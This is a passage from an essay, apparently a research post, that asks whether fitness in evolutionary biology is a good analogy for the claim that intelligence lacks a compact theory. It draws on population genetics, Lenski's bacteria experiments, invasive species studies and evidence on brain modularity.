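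The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a practical consequence. If biologists estimate the fitnesses of two types to be in the ratio 7 to 3, and one generation then produces equal numbers of each, the cause could be chance, which biologists call drift, or the estimate could be wrong. If the estimate came only from counting earlier generations, those counts may also have been due to chance, and checking them against still earlier counts raises the same doubt. The encyclopedia concludes that biologists need some independent knowledge of how each type copes with its surroundings. This is slightly too strong, since repeated experiments can also separate chance from fitness. Chance is unlikely to favour the same type in twelve separate populations. However, biologists can rarely run such repeats in the wild.

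### Theory that takes fitness as given

Other results about selection have more content than the Price equation. In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane asked how often a new beneficial mutation survives. Suppose that its carriers leave 1 + s offspring on average, in a large population where everyone else leaves one, and that individual numbers vary at random around the average in the standard way that statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The probability p that the mutation escapes extinction then satisfies

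1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p).

When s is small, the solution is close to p = 2s. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore disappears about 98 per cent of the time, because its first few carriers are unlucky. Haldane's result applies to any organism that roughly meets its assumptions, whether beetle or bacterium, and whatever the mutation does to the body.

Kin selection is another theory built on fitness. It explains how an animal can evolve to help others at its own expense, and William Hamilton published its central rule in 1964. The Price equation gives a short way to derive it. Suppose that helping costs the helper c offspring and gives its companions b extra offspring. An individual's fitness is then

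w = w₀ − cz + bz*,

where w₀ is a baseline, z is how much the individual helps and z* is how much its companions help. The covariance of w with z is −c Var(z) + b Cov(z*, z). Helping spreads when this is positive, which means when

rb > c, with r = Cov(z*, z)/Var(z).

The quantity r measures how strongly helpers tend to associate with other helpers. Relatives share genes, so r is one half for full siblings in species like ours. A bird that gives up one chick of its own to feed its parents' next brood must add more than two siblings for helping to spread. Demski cited kin selection to show that biologists can build further theory on the concept of fitness, and the derivation supports this. But b and c are inputs, just as w was in the Price equation. Hamilton's rule can't predict how many extra chicks survive when one more adult brings food, so ornithologists have to count them.

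### From traits to fitness

A trait-to-fitness function, which would calculate an organism's fitness from its traits, would supply these missing inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fitness depends on facts too numerous and varied for anyone to define it in terms of them, which is close to what Ngo claimed. One proposal in the survey is to call an organism fitter if it better solves the "design problems" that its environment sets. But every feature of the environment that affects survival or reproduction sets such a problem, and there is no agreed way to count the problems or add up an organism's scores on them.

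Interactions between genes make the rule long even in a constant environment. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has roughly 4,300 genes. If each gene contributed separately to fitness, 4,300 numbers could describe the effect of switching genes off. If the effect of one gene depends on which others are working, the description also needs a number for every pair, which is about 9.2 million, and possibly one for every trio, which is about 13 billion. In 2011, Khan and colleagues studied such interactions on a small scale, using five beneficial mutations that had arisen in one population of *E. coli*. They built all 32 combinations and found that the mutations mostly helped less in bacteria that were already fitter, although one of the five helped more.

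Genes also act through development, so the same genes can produce very different bodies. A female honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on what nurse bees feed it. The queen may lay more than a thousand eggs a day, while a worker usually lays none. Someone who knew the larva's whole genome, but not its diet, could not predict how many offspring it would have.

The environment can also reverse the value of a trait. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against severe malaria, but two copies cause a dangerous blood disease. In places without malaria, the single copy brings no such benefit. An organism's environment also includes other evolving organisms. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three throat colours. Orange males seize large territories from blue males, yellow males sneak into orange territories to mate, and blue males guard their mates closely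 enough to keep yellow males away. The value of an orange throat therefore depends on the colours of neighbouring males, and the mix changes from year to year as each type does well or badly.

All this supports Ngo as far as whole organisms are concerned. For single traits, biologists sometimes do have the equation. Some parasitic wasps lay their eggs inside a fly pupa, where the young mate with one another before the females fly away. A mother alone in a pupa needs only enough sons to fertilise her daughters, since extra sons would merely compete with their brothers. Suppose that n mothers share a pupa, and that one of them makes a fraction s of her young male while the others choose S. In the simplest version of a model that Hamilton published in 1967, her fitness is proportional to

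(1 − s) + s × [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − S)] / [s + (n − 1)S].

The first part counts her daughters, and the rest counts the females that her sons fertilise. When sons make up (n − 1)/2n of every mother's offspring, no mother can gain by changing her own fraction. This fraction is a quarter for two mothers and approaches a half as the number of mothers grows. For a single mother it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. Females of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* produce a larger fraction of sons when they lay alongside others, roughly as the model predicts.

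Hamilton's equation can be this short because it leaves out almost everything about the wasp. Her eyesight, her venom and her skill at finding flies affect how many young she has, but they affect sons and daughters equally, so they cancel out of the comparison. Ngo's claim still stands for any trait whose effects can't be separated from those of the rest of the body, which is probably most traits.

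### Twelve populations of bacteria

Fitness can follow a simple law even without a function that calculates it from an organism's traits. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, his team moves one hundredth of each culture into a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the team freezes samples that it can revive later. To measure fitness, the researchers put evolved bacteria and their ancestor in the same flask and compare how fast they multiply. If the evolved type doubles eight times while the ancestor doubles five, its relative fitness is 8/5, or 1.6.

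Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, analysed 50,000 generations of these measurements. They compared two formulas for the average fitness w after t generations, each with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

- a hyperbola, w = 1 + at/(t + b), which levels off at a ceiling of 1 + a;
- a power law, w = (bt + 1)^a, which rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling.

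The power law fitted better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later measurements well, while the hyperbola predicted values that were too low. With a at roughly 0.095 and b at roughly 0.005, the power law gives a fitness of 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.45 after 10,000 and 1.69 after 50,000. Lenski and colleagues reported in 2015 that the power law still did better than the hyperbola after another 10,000 generations.

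A power law follows from two general assumptions. The first is that *E. coli* in these flasks don't exchange genes, so beneficial mutations in different cells compete and many are lost. The second is that each new beneficial mutation tends to help less the fitter the bacterium already is, as Khan and colleagues had found. The model doesn't specify which genes change or what they do. Here the particular mechanisms average out to some extent, and a short formula describes the result.

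This regularity does not hold at a finer scale. Couce and colleagues (2024) disabled genes one at a time in the ancestor and in its descendants up to 50,000 generations later. The proportion of harmful mutations hardly changed and the proportion of beneficial ones fell sharply, but the specific mutations that were beneficial changed quickly. Nobody could have predicted from the curve that one population would begin to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations and grow several times denser. Citrate had been in every flask from the start. When researchers reran evolution from frozen samples, citrate-eaters reappeared mostly in samples from later generations, so the change seems to have depended on earlier mutations. None of the other eleven populations had made the same change.

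The choice between the two curves also bears on Ngo's 2020 statement that he accepted the concept of fitness but wasn't a realist about "perfect fitness", because he didn't think the extreme cases made sense. If fitness in Lenski's flasks had followed a hyperbola, perfect fitness would have meant the curve's upper limit. The power law has no upper limit, although doubling fitness from 1.69 would take about 74 million generations, or some 30,000 years at the experiment's pace. Physical limits on how fast a cell can divide must matter eventually, so the power law can't hold indefinitely. But over the range the team has measured, biologists can accurately describe how fitness improves without any account of the ideal bacterium.

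### The dispute over the comparison

In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Kosoy rejected his account of fitness as "entirely wrong". She said that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, pointed to the Price equation and described evolution as a theory that can be expressed mathematically, "with some hard-to-specify inputs like fitness".

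In describing fitness this way, Filan concedes Ngo's claim. If fitness is the input that is hard to specify, the theory that uses it can be exact without explaining how an animal's traits produce its fitness. Shah replied similarly, agreeing that the mathematics of natural selection, together with genetics, makes very precise predictions and fits the real world well. He denied only that a better mathematical understanding of what makes particular animals fit had made much difference. Ngo also accepted mathematical models of evolution as "certainly true" and doubted only their practical use.

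Demski's position was the most unusual, because he defended MIRI's research but thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum. He accepted that, strictly speaking, an organism has no single fitness function, because each individual starts in slightly different surroundings, nearer to some sources of food than others. He didn't think this mattered, since biologists find fitness important anyway, and he hoped for a theory that would do for rational agents what the theory of evolution did for animals. He and Shah then misunderstood each other for a while, because Demski had moved from fitness to the theory of evolution and Shah read one as the other. Shah later edited his comment to replace "evolution" with "fitness". In much of the dispute, likewise, one side is discussing the theory that uses fitness values while the other is discussing where those values come from.

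Fitness has been formalised quite well, judged by the four senses of formalisation. Biologists have a measure that works for most organisms, provided they account for variation and the long run. They have class laws with real content, such as Haldane's. They also have a limited recipe, because anyone who follows Lenski's procedure can expect to get bacteria that are fitter in the flasks where they evolved, without knowing which mutations will be responsible. They have no general trait formula, only formulas for certain traits in simple settings.

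So Ngo was right about the equation he had in mind, but fitness is a poor example to use in support of a general scepticism about theory. Kosoy and Demski could be content if intelligence turned out to be just like fitness. Researchers could then expect exact results about how intelligence grows and what limits it, though they would never be able to work out a mind's abilities from its parts.

But intelligence may be harder to formalise than the comparison with fitness suggests. The theory of selection works because all the effects of every trait, from eyesight to venom, combine in one quantity, the number of descendants, which also determines what the next generation looks like. Biologists therefore don't have to decide how much good eyesight is worth compared with strong venom. No comparable process combines a person's skill at chess, cooking and calming a frightened child, so a theorist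 of intelligence has to choose how much weight to give each.

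## What success in new environments shows

Ngo's reply to the argument from generality depends on the fact that some animals thrive in places where their ancestors never lived. They can do so in at least four ways, and some of these are much more like a person learning to prove theorems than others.

### How animals succeed where they did not evolve

In the simplest case, an animal already has traits that happen to suit the new place. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. It climbs well, hunts at night and eats birds, and Guam's forest birds had evolved without any predator like it. Within about forty years it had wiped out most of the island's native forest bird species. The snake could hunt on Guam much as its ancestors had in Melanesia, so it didn't have to do anything new.

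Yeast can have the same kind of luck. *Evolution of haploid and diploid populations* describes lineages that evolved on glycerol and ethanol, some of which also had high fitness in conditions they had never encountered. But even populations with the same history can differ in how well they do in new conditions. *Dynamics and variability in the pleiotropic effects of adaptation* describes separate populations that evolved in the same medium, which contained acetic acid, and were then tested at 21 and 37 °C. Some did well at both temperatures, some badly at both, and the rest well at only one.

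An animal's development can also adjust to its surroundings. *Daphnia lumholtzi*, a water flea from Africa, Asia and Australia, appeared in Texas around 1990 and then spread through much of the United States. When it grows up in water that smells of fish, it develops long spines on its head and tail that make it hard for small fish to swallow. In water without fish, the same genes produce shorter spines.

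Other animals learn. Black rats, which spread from South Asia along with people, now live in pine plantations in Israel, where there is little to eat except pine seeds. A rat has to strip a cone's scales in the right order, starting at the base and following the spiral upwards, to get more energy from the seeds than it uses reaching them. Joseph Terkel and his colleagues found that adult rats from elsewhere rarely worked this out. Young rats learned it if they grew up with a mother who stripped cones, even if she wasn't their own.

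A population can also evolve after it arrives. In Europe, the fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura* has larger wings in the north than in the south. It reached western North America around 1982, and about ten years later biologists found no such pattern there. In 2000, Raymond Huey and colleagues reported that the pattern had evolved there too. Northern flies had larger wings even when the researchers raised all the flies in the same laboratory conditions, although the extra length was in a different part of the wing than in Europe.

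Ngo could use any of these animals as an example, but only the rats did something like what people do in an unfamiliar field.

### Large brains and introduced species

Learning may explain much of the success of introduced birds and mammals. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005) examined more than 600 introductions of birds around the world. Species with larger brains for their body mass established themselves more often. The researchers attributed this to innovation, since larger-brained birds also more often invent new ways of feeding.

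Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) repeated the test with mammals in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*. They defined an introduction as the arrival of a species, with human help, on an island or in a mainland state outside its native range, and a success as an introduction that produced a lasting population. They left out introductions from the previous twenty years, those with an uncertain outcome, and those with no record of how many animals were introduced. This left 513 introductions of 100 species. They had brain measurements for 66 of the species, which accounted for about 440 of the introductions.

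Bigger animals have bigger brains, so the researchers calculated how much larger or smaller each species' brain was than expected for its body size. They did this within each order of mammals, comparing rodents with rodents and carnivores with carnivores. Relative brain size predicted success, but neither brain mass nor body mass did by itself. The p-value for relative brain size was 0.029, which means that chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 3 times in 100.

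Something other than brain size might explain the association. For example, people might have released larger-brained species in greater numbers or taken them to places that are easier to colonise. Sol and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of animals released, the region, and the tendency of related species to have similar results. They also tested the number of habitats each species uses, its fecundity, its mating system, the size of its native range, and whether it had been introduced to an island. The association became stronger with these controls. Its p-value was 0.008 when they included every factor and 0.005 when they kept only the ones that mattered. In the analysis with fewer factors, a mammal with twice the expected brain size has 1.8 times the odds of success if the logarithms are base 10, or 3.8 times if they are natural. If mammals succeed 77 per cent of the time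 on average, this would raise the chance to 86 or 93 per cent.

The researchers also tried to rule out the possibility that introduced mammals succeed because the new place happens to resemble home. If that were the reason, mammals introduced within their own biogeographical region should do better than those introduced outside it. They didn't, but the test is crude because one of these regions includes both Norway and Morocco.

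Later studies have given mixed results. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* supports the bird study more directly, because it measures innovation rather than brain size. Across 247 species, the more innovative ones established themselves more often (p = 0.002). According to *Smart Moves*, a study of amphibians and reptiles, larger-brained species did better in six of seven regions but worse in Australasia, possibly because a large brain needs too much energy where food is scarce. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports a study of 133 fish introductions that found no effect, but the study covered only 17 species and could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* also found no effect among parrots in the United States (p = 0.341), where only the time since a species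 first arrived mattered. The researchers call their model cursory, and it leaves out how many birds people had released, which was the best predictor of success among mammals.

Even in birds, large-brained species may do better in new environments partly because they tend to come from difficult ones. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared more than 1,200 species and found that brains are larger relative to body size where the environment varies more. A bird from a strongly seasonal region already copes with cold and changing food supplies, so hardiness might help it succeed elsewhere regardless of its intelligence.

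If learning is even part of the explanation, it complicates Ngo's comparison, because some of the fitness in it is a product of intelligence. The rats did well among the pines because they could learn. Because their success came from learning, they can serve as an example of wide success without a compact theory only if learning has no such theory, which is the point in dispute. One could even take the link with brain size as a sign that intelligence has a common core.

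Ngo can avoid this circle by choosing organisms that learn little or nothing, such as water fleas or Japanese knotweed, which has no nervous system but has spread across Europe and North America. His reply therefore still works, but the examples that support it best are the least similar to human thought.

### How often introductions fail

Species that spread after release, such as rabbits in Australia, are better known than those that soon died out. In the mammal study, 343 of 446 attempts (77 per cent) succeeded. The true failure rate is probably higher than the remaining 23 per cent, because people who released deer for hunting chose places where they expected deer to live. Also, when a few animals escape from a ship and die, usually nobody records it.

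In 1996 Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed a rough rule that one in ten imported species appear in the wild, one in ten of those establish themselves, and one in ten of those become pests. Birds and mammals do much better, as the 77 per cent shows, but the rule gives some idea of how rare successful invaders can be.

Even rabbits failed to spread across mainland Australia for seventy years after the first British colonists brought them to Sydney in 1788, although people brought in many more during that time. In 2022 geneticists traced the invasion to a single shipment of 1859, which included animals of wild ancestry. Most of the earlier rabbits had been tame.

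These failures weaken Ngo's reply somewhat. Species often fail even when people move them to places that look suitable, so we can't explain human generality by assuming that anything shaped by evolution can be expected to do well in new surroundings.

### Predicting the fitness of yeast

Fitness in a new environment might also be easier to predict than Ngo's comparison suggests. In *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020) studied 292 yeast mutants that had adapted to flasks with limited glucose. Each mutant carried its own DNA barcode. The researchers grew the mutants together with their ancestor, sequenced the barcodes every few generations, and calculated each mutant's fitness from how quickly its barcode became more or less common.

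They did this in 45 environments. In 25 of them, conditions were the same as in the original flasks or differed so little that fitness hardly changed. The other 20 differed much more. Some had added salt or drugs, for example, and in others the yeast got fresh food after a longer or shorter time.

Their model assumes that each mutation alters a few hidden traits, and that each trait matters more in some environments than in others. The fitness of mutant i in environment j is then

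f(i, j) = p(i, 1)e(1, j) + p(i, 2)e(2, j) + … + p(i, k)e(k, j).

Here p(i, 1) is how much mutant i alters the first trait, e(1, j) is how much that trait matters in environment j, and k is the number of traits. The researchers inferred these traits from the fitness data instead of choosing or measuring them. They used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the hidden traits that best reproduce a table of fitness values. In the 25 similar environments, they could distinguish eight traits from measurement error. The first accounted for 95 per cent of the variation and was essentially each mutant's average fitness in the original flasks.

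An invented example with two traits shows how the model makes a prediction. Suppose mutant A alters only the first trait, by 1 unit, and has a fitness of −0.5 in salt. The first trait must then have a weight of −0.5 in salt. Mutant B alters both traits by 1 unit and has a fitness of 0.1, so the second trait must have a weight of 0.6. Mutant C, which nobody has grown in salt, alters the first trait by 0.5 and the second by 2. Its predicted fitness there is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 2 × 0.6 = 0.95.

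Kinsler and colleagues built the model from 60 mutants in the 25 similar environments and predicted the fitness of the other 232 in each of the 20 dissimilar ones. The predictions accounted for between 29 and 95 per cent of the variation, depending on the environment. In one with slightly more glucose and a different flask, the eight-trait model explained 95 per cent, and a model with only the first trait explained 51. In salt, the eight-trait model explained 72 per cent. The one-trait model did worse there than guessing the average fitness for every mutant, because some of the best mutants in the original flasks did very badly in salt.

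Traits that hardly matter in the environment where a mutation was selected can matter a great deal elsewhere, which is how a mutation can turn out to be useful in an environment that played no part in its selection. In the similar environments, the three smallest traits added only about 1 per cent to the variation the model explained. When the yeast had to wait six days for fresh food, the five largest traits explained 25 per cent of the variation and the full model explained 46 per cent, so the three smallest accounted for nearly half of what the full model explained.

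However, the model can't predict fitness from a description of the new environment. Researchers have to grow some of the mutants in salt to find out how much each trait matters there, as with A and B in the example. They also have to know a mutant's fitness in the similar environments before they can estimate its traits, so they are predicting some fitness values from others. The model isn't especially short either. For 292 mutants and 25 environments, it needs 8 × (292 + 25) = 2,536 numbers, about a third of the 7,300 fitness values it summarises.

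A larger experiment tested whether the same few traits matter everywhere. In *Genotype-fitness mapping of adaptive mutants reveals shifting low-dimensional structure across divergent environments*, Ghosh, Kinsler and colleagues (2026) studied about 4,000 yeast mutants in three quite different starting conditions: fresh food every two days, every day, or every two days with salt. They made about twenty small changes to each condition, such as raising the temperature by two degrees. For the mutants they examined most closely, they could distinguish three or four hidden traits from noise in each condition, but these traits only partly overlapped between conditions. The traits found in one condition explained less of what happened in another, even when the researchers recalculated how much each trait mattered. The researchers suggest that only a few of a cell's functions limit its growth at any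 one time, much as a plant short of nitrogen gains nothing from extra phosphorus.

In their commentary on this work, *Does adaption require a complex symphony or just “three chords and the truth?”* (2026), Udekwu and Marx say the method is in some sense "retrodiction", because the hidden traits emerge only from a statistical analysis after the event. They also point out that all these mutants arose early in adaptation, when only a few kinds of mutation help much. Experiments with much wider collections of mutants have found about a hundred distinct patterns of response. Udekwu and Marx expect that many more traits would matter if researchers tested a wider range of mutations in settings closer to nature.

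Kinsler and colleagues inferred the traits in their yeast model from fitness itself, and nobody yet knows what most of them correspond to in the cell, so the model isn't the trait formula that Ngo doubted. But the results count against his stronger remark that the rule for fitness requires a description of the whole organism and its surroundings. For closely related yeast in laboratory flasks, eight numbers per mutant captured much of the variation in fitness in most environments. The rule may be fairly simple in each environment but very complicated overall, because it differs between environments.

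### What the reply can refute

The force of Ngo's counterexample depends on the claim it is meant to refute. One such claim is that generality entails a compact theory, meaning that nothing could succeed so widely without one. A single case of wide success without a compact theory would refute this. Fitness is such a case if a compact theory has to be a trait formula, but not if a class law is enough, because biologists have class laws about fitness.

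A weaker claim is that generality is evidence for a compact theory. A counterexample can't refute this, just as a wet street is evidence of rain even though street cleaners sometimes wet it too. The more often generality arises without a compact theory, the weaker the evidence is.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the probability of a compact theory is 0.3 before anyone considers generality, and the probability of human-like generality is 0.9 if there is such a theory. If it is 0.6 without one, Bayes' rule gives

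(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 = 0.39.

If it is only 0.1 without one, the result is 0.27/0.34, or 0.79.

| Probability of generality without a compact theory | Probability of a compact theory, given generality |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 |

The comparison with animals raises the probability of a compact theory only by raising the number in the left-hand column, so people who are unsure whether the comparison is sound should choose an intermediate value. Suppose someone would choose 0.6 if it is sound and 0.1 if it is worthless, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 0.35, which makes the probability of a compact theory 0.52, still well above the 0.3 they started with.

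The left-hand number is the probability that a mind with no compact theory behind it would master fields as far apart as cooking and number theory. We shouldn't take it from the mammal study, where 77 per cent of introductions succeeded, because that figure is about animals such as deer and rats settling in another country. The success of introduced species is evidence about this probability only if it is similar enough to ours.

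### How fitness differs from intelligence

The most important difference between an invader's success and human success is breadth. An invader's new home usually resembles its old one in the ways that matter most. Rabbits evolved in the dry grassland and scrub of Spain and did best in southern Australia, but they are still scarce in the tropical north. Humans evolved as foragers and can do algebra, which seems much further from foraging than southern Australia is from Spain. A rabbit that could also live in the sea would be a closer parallel to human generality. Even wide success among animals is narrow by comparison, which is a good reason to keep the left-hand number fairly low.

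Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, argues that general intelligence is an adaptation to abstract relations that recur in nearly every problem, including similarity, cause and effect, and the tendency of some things to vary together. It can't be an adaptation to novelty itself, as some psychologists have proposed it is, because natural selection can only build adaptations to conditions that recur over many generations, and a truly new problem has never occurred before. A hunter who infers from tracks that a deer has passed and a doctor who infers a disease from a rash both reason from effect to cause. On this view, a new field such as medicine partly resembles the environment humans are adapted to.

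If Koenigshofer is right, humans are more like the rabbits than they seem. That supports Ngo's view, but it also supports his opponents', because a few relations that recur in nearly every problem are the kind of thing a compact theory might describe. The argument also depends on general intelligence being an adaptation. The tree snake succeeded on Guam without being adapted to it, and the ability to do mathematics could likewise be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes.

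Humans also adjust faster than evolving populations. The fruit flies needed many generations to evolve their new wings, as some flies left more offspring than others. A child can learn algebra in a few years with the brain she was born with. The difference is smaller than it seems, because hardly anyone would invent algebra alone. She learns it from people to whom earlier generations passed it down, as the young rats learned from their mothers. But each child still has to understand it, and she does this without any selection among brains.

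A rabbit's fitness in Spain and its fitness in Australia are separate quantities, and there is no reason to expect one short rule to explain both. People who call someone intelligent usually mean that she has an ability she can take from one field to another, so a better biological comparison would be with a species' ability to establish itself in many environments. Biologists have no compact theory of this ability either, but they can partly predict it from the number of habitats a species already uses and, at least in birds and mammals, from its brain size.

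## What the generality of human thought shows

The main objection to Ngo's argument is that human intelligence works in many fields it never evolved for, which suggests that a compact theory of it is possible. Invasive animals weaken this inference somewhat, because they also thrive in environments they did not evolve in, but their success is much narrower than ours. The inference is much stronger if human generality comes from a single reusable mechanism than if it comes from many specialised ones, or mostly from what people learn from others.

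### From handaxes to reactors

Yudkowsky and Soares give the objection its strongest form in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The genes that built brains able to chip handaxes also built brains able to make spears and bows, and more or less the same genes built the brains that invented agriculture, guns and nuclear reactors. Nobody's ancestors left more descendants because they could control a chain reaction, so natural selection can't have shaped the brain specifically for building reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the genes were exploiting some underlying pattern that helps with all these tasks.

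They also describe evidence that would have counted against their view. Bees build hives but can't build dams, and humans might have been just as specialised, unable to build a nuclear reactor until a brain area for that task had evolved. If neuroscientists had found brains like that, they could reasonably have suspected that every task had its own principles.

Another chapter of the supplement, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, compares two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, one by one. Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere. A town with 30 destinations has 30 × 29 = 870 routes from one to another, and a single map covers them all. Yudkowsky and Soares think some kinds of learning are like Beth's, but they admit that nobody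 has a mature formal theory of generality, or a way of counting environments and challenges that would make the idea exact.

The handaxe argument is good evidence against a separate mechanism for every task, though some of its details are imprecise. The oldest known handaxes are about 1.76 million years old, and the people who made them had brains roughly two thirds the size of ours, so "more or less the same genes" includes a lot of change. The argument works better if it starts with the people of 50,000 years ago. Bees are also more flexible than the contrast with humans suggests. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues taught bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target for sugar water, a task unlike anything bees do in nature.

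The argument also omits a possibility between a separate mechanism for every task and one pattern behind them all. A brain could have many specialised mechanisms, each useful for several tasks, and handle a new task by combining them in a new way.

### The Swiss army knife

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, compared the mind to a Swiss army knife. Each of its tools evolved for a problem that our ancestors faced repeatedly, such as choosing a mate or catching a cheat. They thought all-purpose tools would work less well than specialised ones. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, quote their remark that jacks of all trades "achieve generality only at the price of broad ineptitude".

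Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason invented. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. Which ones must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back? The answer is E and 7, but most people get it wrong. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox changed the cards to "beer", "cola", "22" and "16", and the rule to "anyone drinking beer must be over 19". About three quarters of their students correctly chose "beer" and "16", although the logic is the same. Cosmides argued that people have a special mechanism for detecting cheats. Her critics think people may instead be good at reasoning about permission, or about situations they know. On either account, people don't solve these puzzles by applying one general logic to whatever is on the cards.

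The economist Robin Hanson holds a similar view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he says that brains are smart mainly because they have many powerful but not fully general tools and use many of them for each task. He points out that most of the value in industry and education lies in a large number of specific tools, and asks why intelligence should be different. He suspects that people expect a simple essence because they think of intelligence as the quality that the best academics have. In his example, they assume that the mathematician John von Neumann's mind was better than other people's in about five ways, when it could have been better in 100,000.

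A brain with 20 tools that uses five of them for each task has 15,504 possible combinations, so wide competence doesn't require one mechanism that does everything. However, something has to pick a suitable five for a task that nobody has met before, and this itself looks like a general ability. Hanson's evidence from industry has the same weakness, since firms can use very specialised tools because they employ people who can learn to use any of them.

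Hanson said he could change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. Language models are some evidence against his view, since one training method makes them good at many tasks, but he could reply that the training produces many small tools inside them.

### Evidence from brains and animals

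Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, gathered evidence on whether efficient general-purpose thinking follows from simple principles or has to be a collection of special solutions. They concluded that the evidence modestly favoured simple principles, but called it extremely preliminary.

Salamon and colleagues began with brain size, citing studies in which larger brains went with greater intelligence among people, among rats and across species. Engineers can make a parallel computer faster by adding more circuits of the same design. If evolution can similarly make an animal more intelligent by adding more of the structures it already has, the design must be fairly uniform. If intelligence is instead a list of special tricks, each increase requires new tricks. They compared this to the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half will produce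 the numbers in the second.

The human part of this evidence has weakened. In the 2005 analysis they relied on, the correlation between brain volume and test scores was 0.33. In a larger one by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues in 2015, it was 0.24, so brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in scores, rather than the 11 per cent implied by the earlier figure. Across species, the number of neurons in the cortex seems to matter more than brain weight. An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours, but its cortex has some 5.6 billion neurons and ours has 16 billion. Even this measure has exceptions, such as the long-finned pilot whale, which has about 37 billion.

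There is better evidence for the idea that evolution can simply add more of the same. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues gave marmoset fetuses a gene that humans have and other living primates lack, and the fetuses grew a larger cortex with more neurons. Nobody knows whether the animals would have been cleverer, because the researchers ended the pregnancies before birth.

None of this rules out the Swiss army knife, which would also work better if every blade were larger. The evidence on size supports the claim that a simple change can improve many abilities at once, whether or not they share a mechanism.

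Salamon and colleagues also noted that complex learning evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses resembled a flatworm, so complex learning seems relatively easy to evolve once an animal has a simple nervous system. In 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues strengthened the case for separate origins by reporting that circuits with similar functions in bird and mammal brains develop in different places and from different cells.

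The fact that a trait evolved several times independently doesn't settle whether there is a compact theory of it. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved wings independently, and the same physics of lift applies to every wing. Animals have evolved venom about a hundred times, but venoms attack the body in so many chemical ways that no short theory covers them. Intelligence is more like flight if the problem of learning restricts its solutions as strongly as air restricts wings.

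One item on their list counted the other way. Hanson had argued that nervous systems might be a fluke that never happens on most planets with life, and that we see it on Earth only because we couldn't exist without it. There is now some doubt about this, because the nerve nets of comb jellies are so unlike those of other animals that some biologists think nervous systems evolved twice.

### Mental arithmetic and rewired ferrets

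Humans are good at seeing and finding their way, but bad at long mental calculations. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes only 16 single-digit products and some addition, yet most people need paper. This would be strange if the brain contained an efficient all-purpose reasoner. Salamon and colleagues follow the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks people use abilities they have to imitate ones they lack, for example by treating abstract ideas as visible objects.

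Later studies have supported this explanation. In 2012 Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who calculate by imagining an abacus. The children seemed to store each column of beads as a visual object, and could manage only three or four columns, about as many objects as people can hold in visual memory. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of mathematicians who were judging advanced mathematical statements. The active areas lay outside the usual language areas, and most of them also respond to simple numbers.

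Arithmetic is therefore better evidence for the toolkit than for one general mechanism. Salamon and colleagues likewise infer that specific abilities evolve more easily than general-purpose thinking, and that many different sets of them can approximate general intelligence. If so, a theory would have to explain how abilities can substitute for one another. Their comparison with machines is out of date, however. In 2010 they wrote that brains far outperformed AI programs at most visual tasks, but programs now match people at many of them.

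Experiments on ferrets are some of the best evidence for a common mechanism. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to a part of the brain that normally relays signals from the ears. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eyes, and many of its cells came to respond to light. In 2000 Sur's group reported that some of these cells responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do, although the cells were less neatly arranged than in the visual cortex.

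Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur then tested whether the animals could use these signals. They rewired one side of each ferret's brain and taught the ferret to go to one spout when it heard a sound and to another when it saw a light with its normal side. When they showed a light only to the rewired side, the ferrets mostly went to the light spout. They seemed to be seeing with tissue normally used for hearing.

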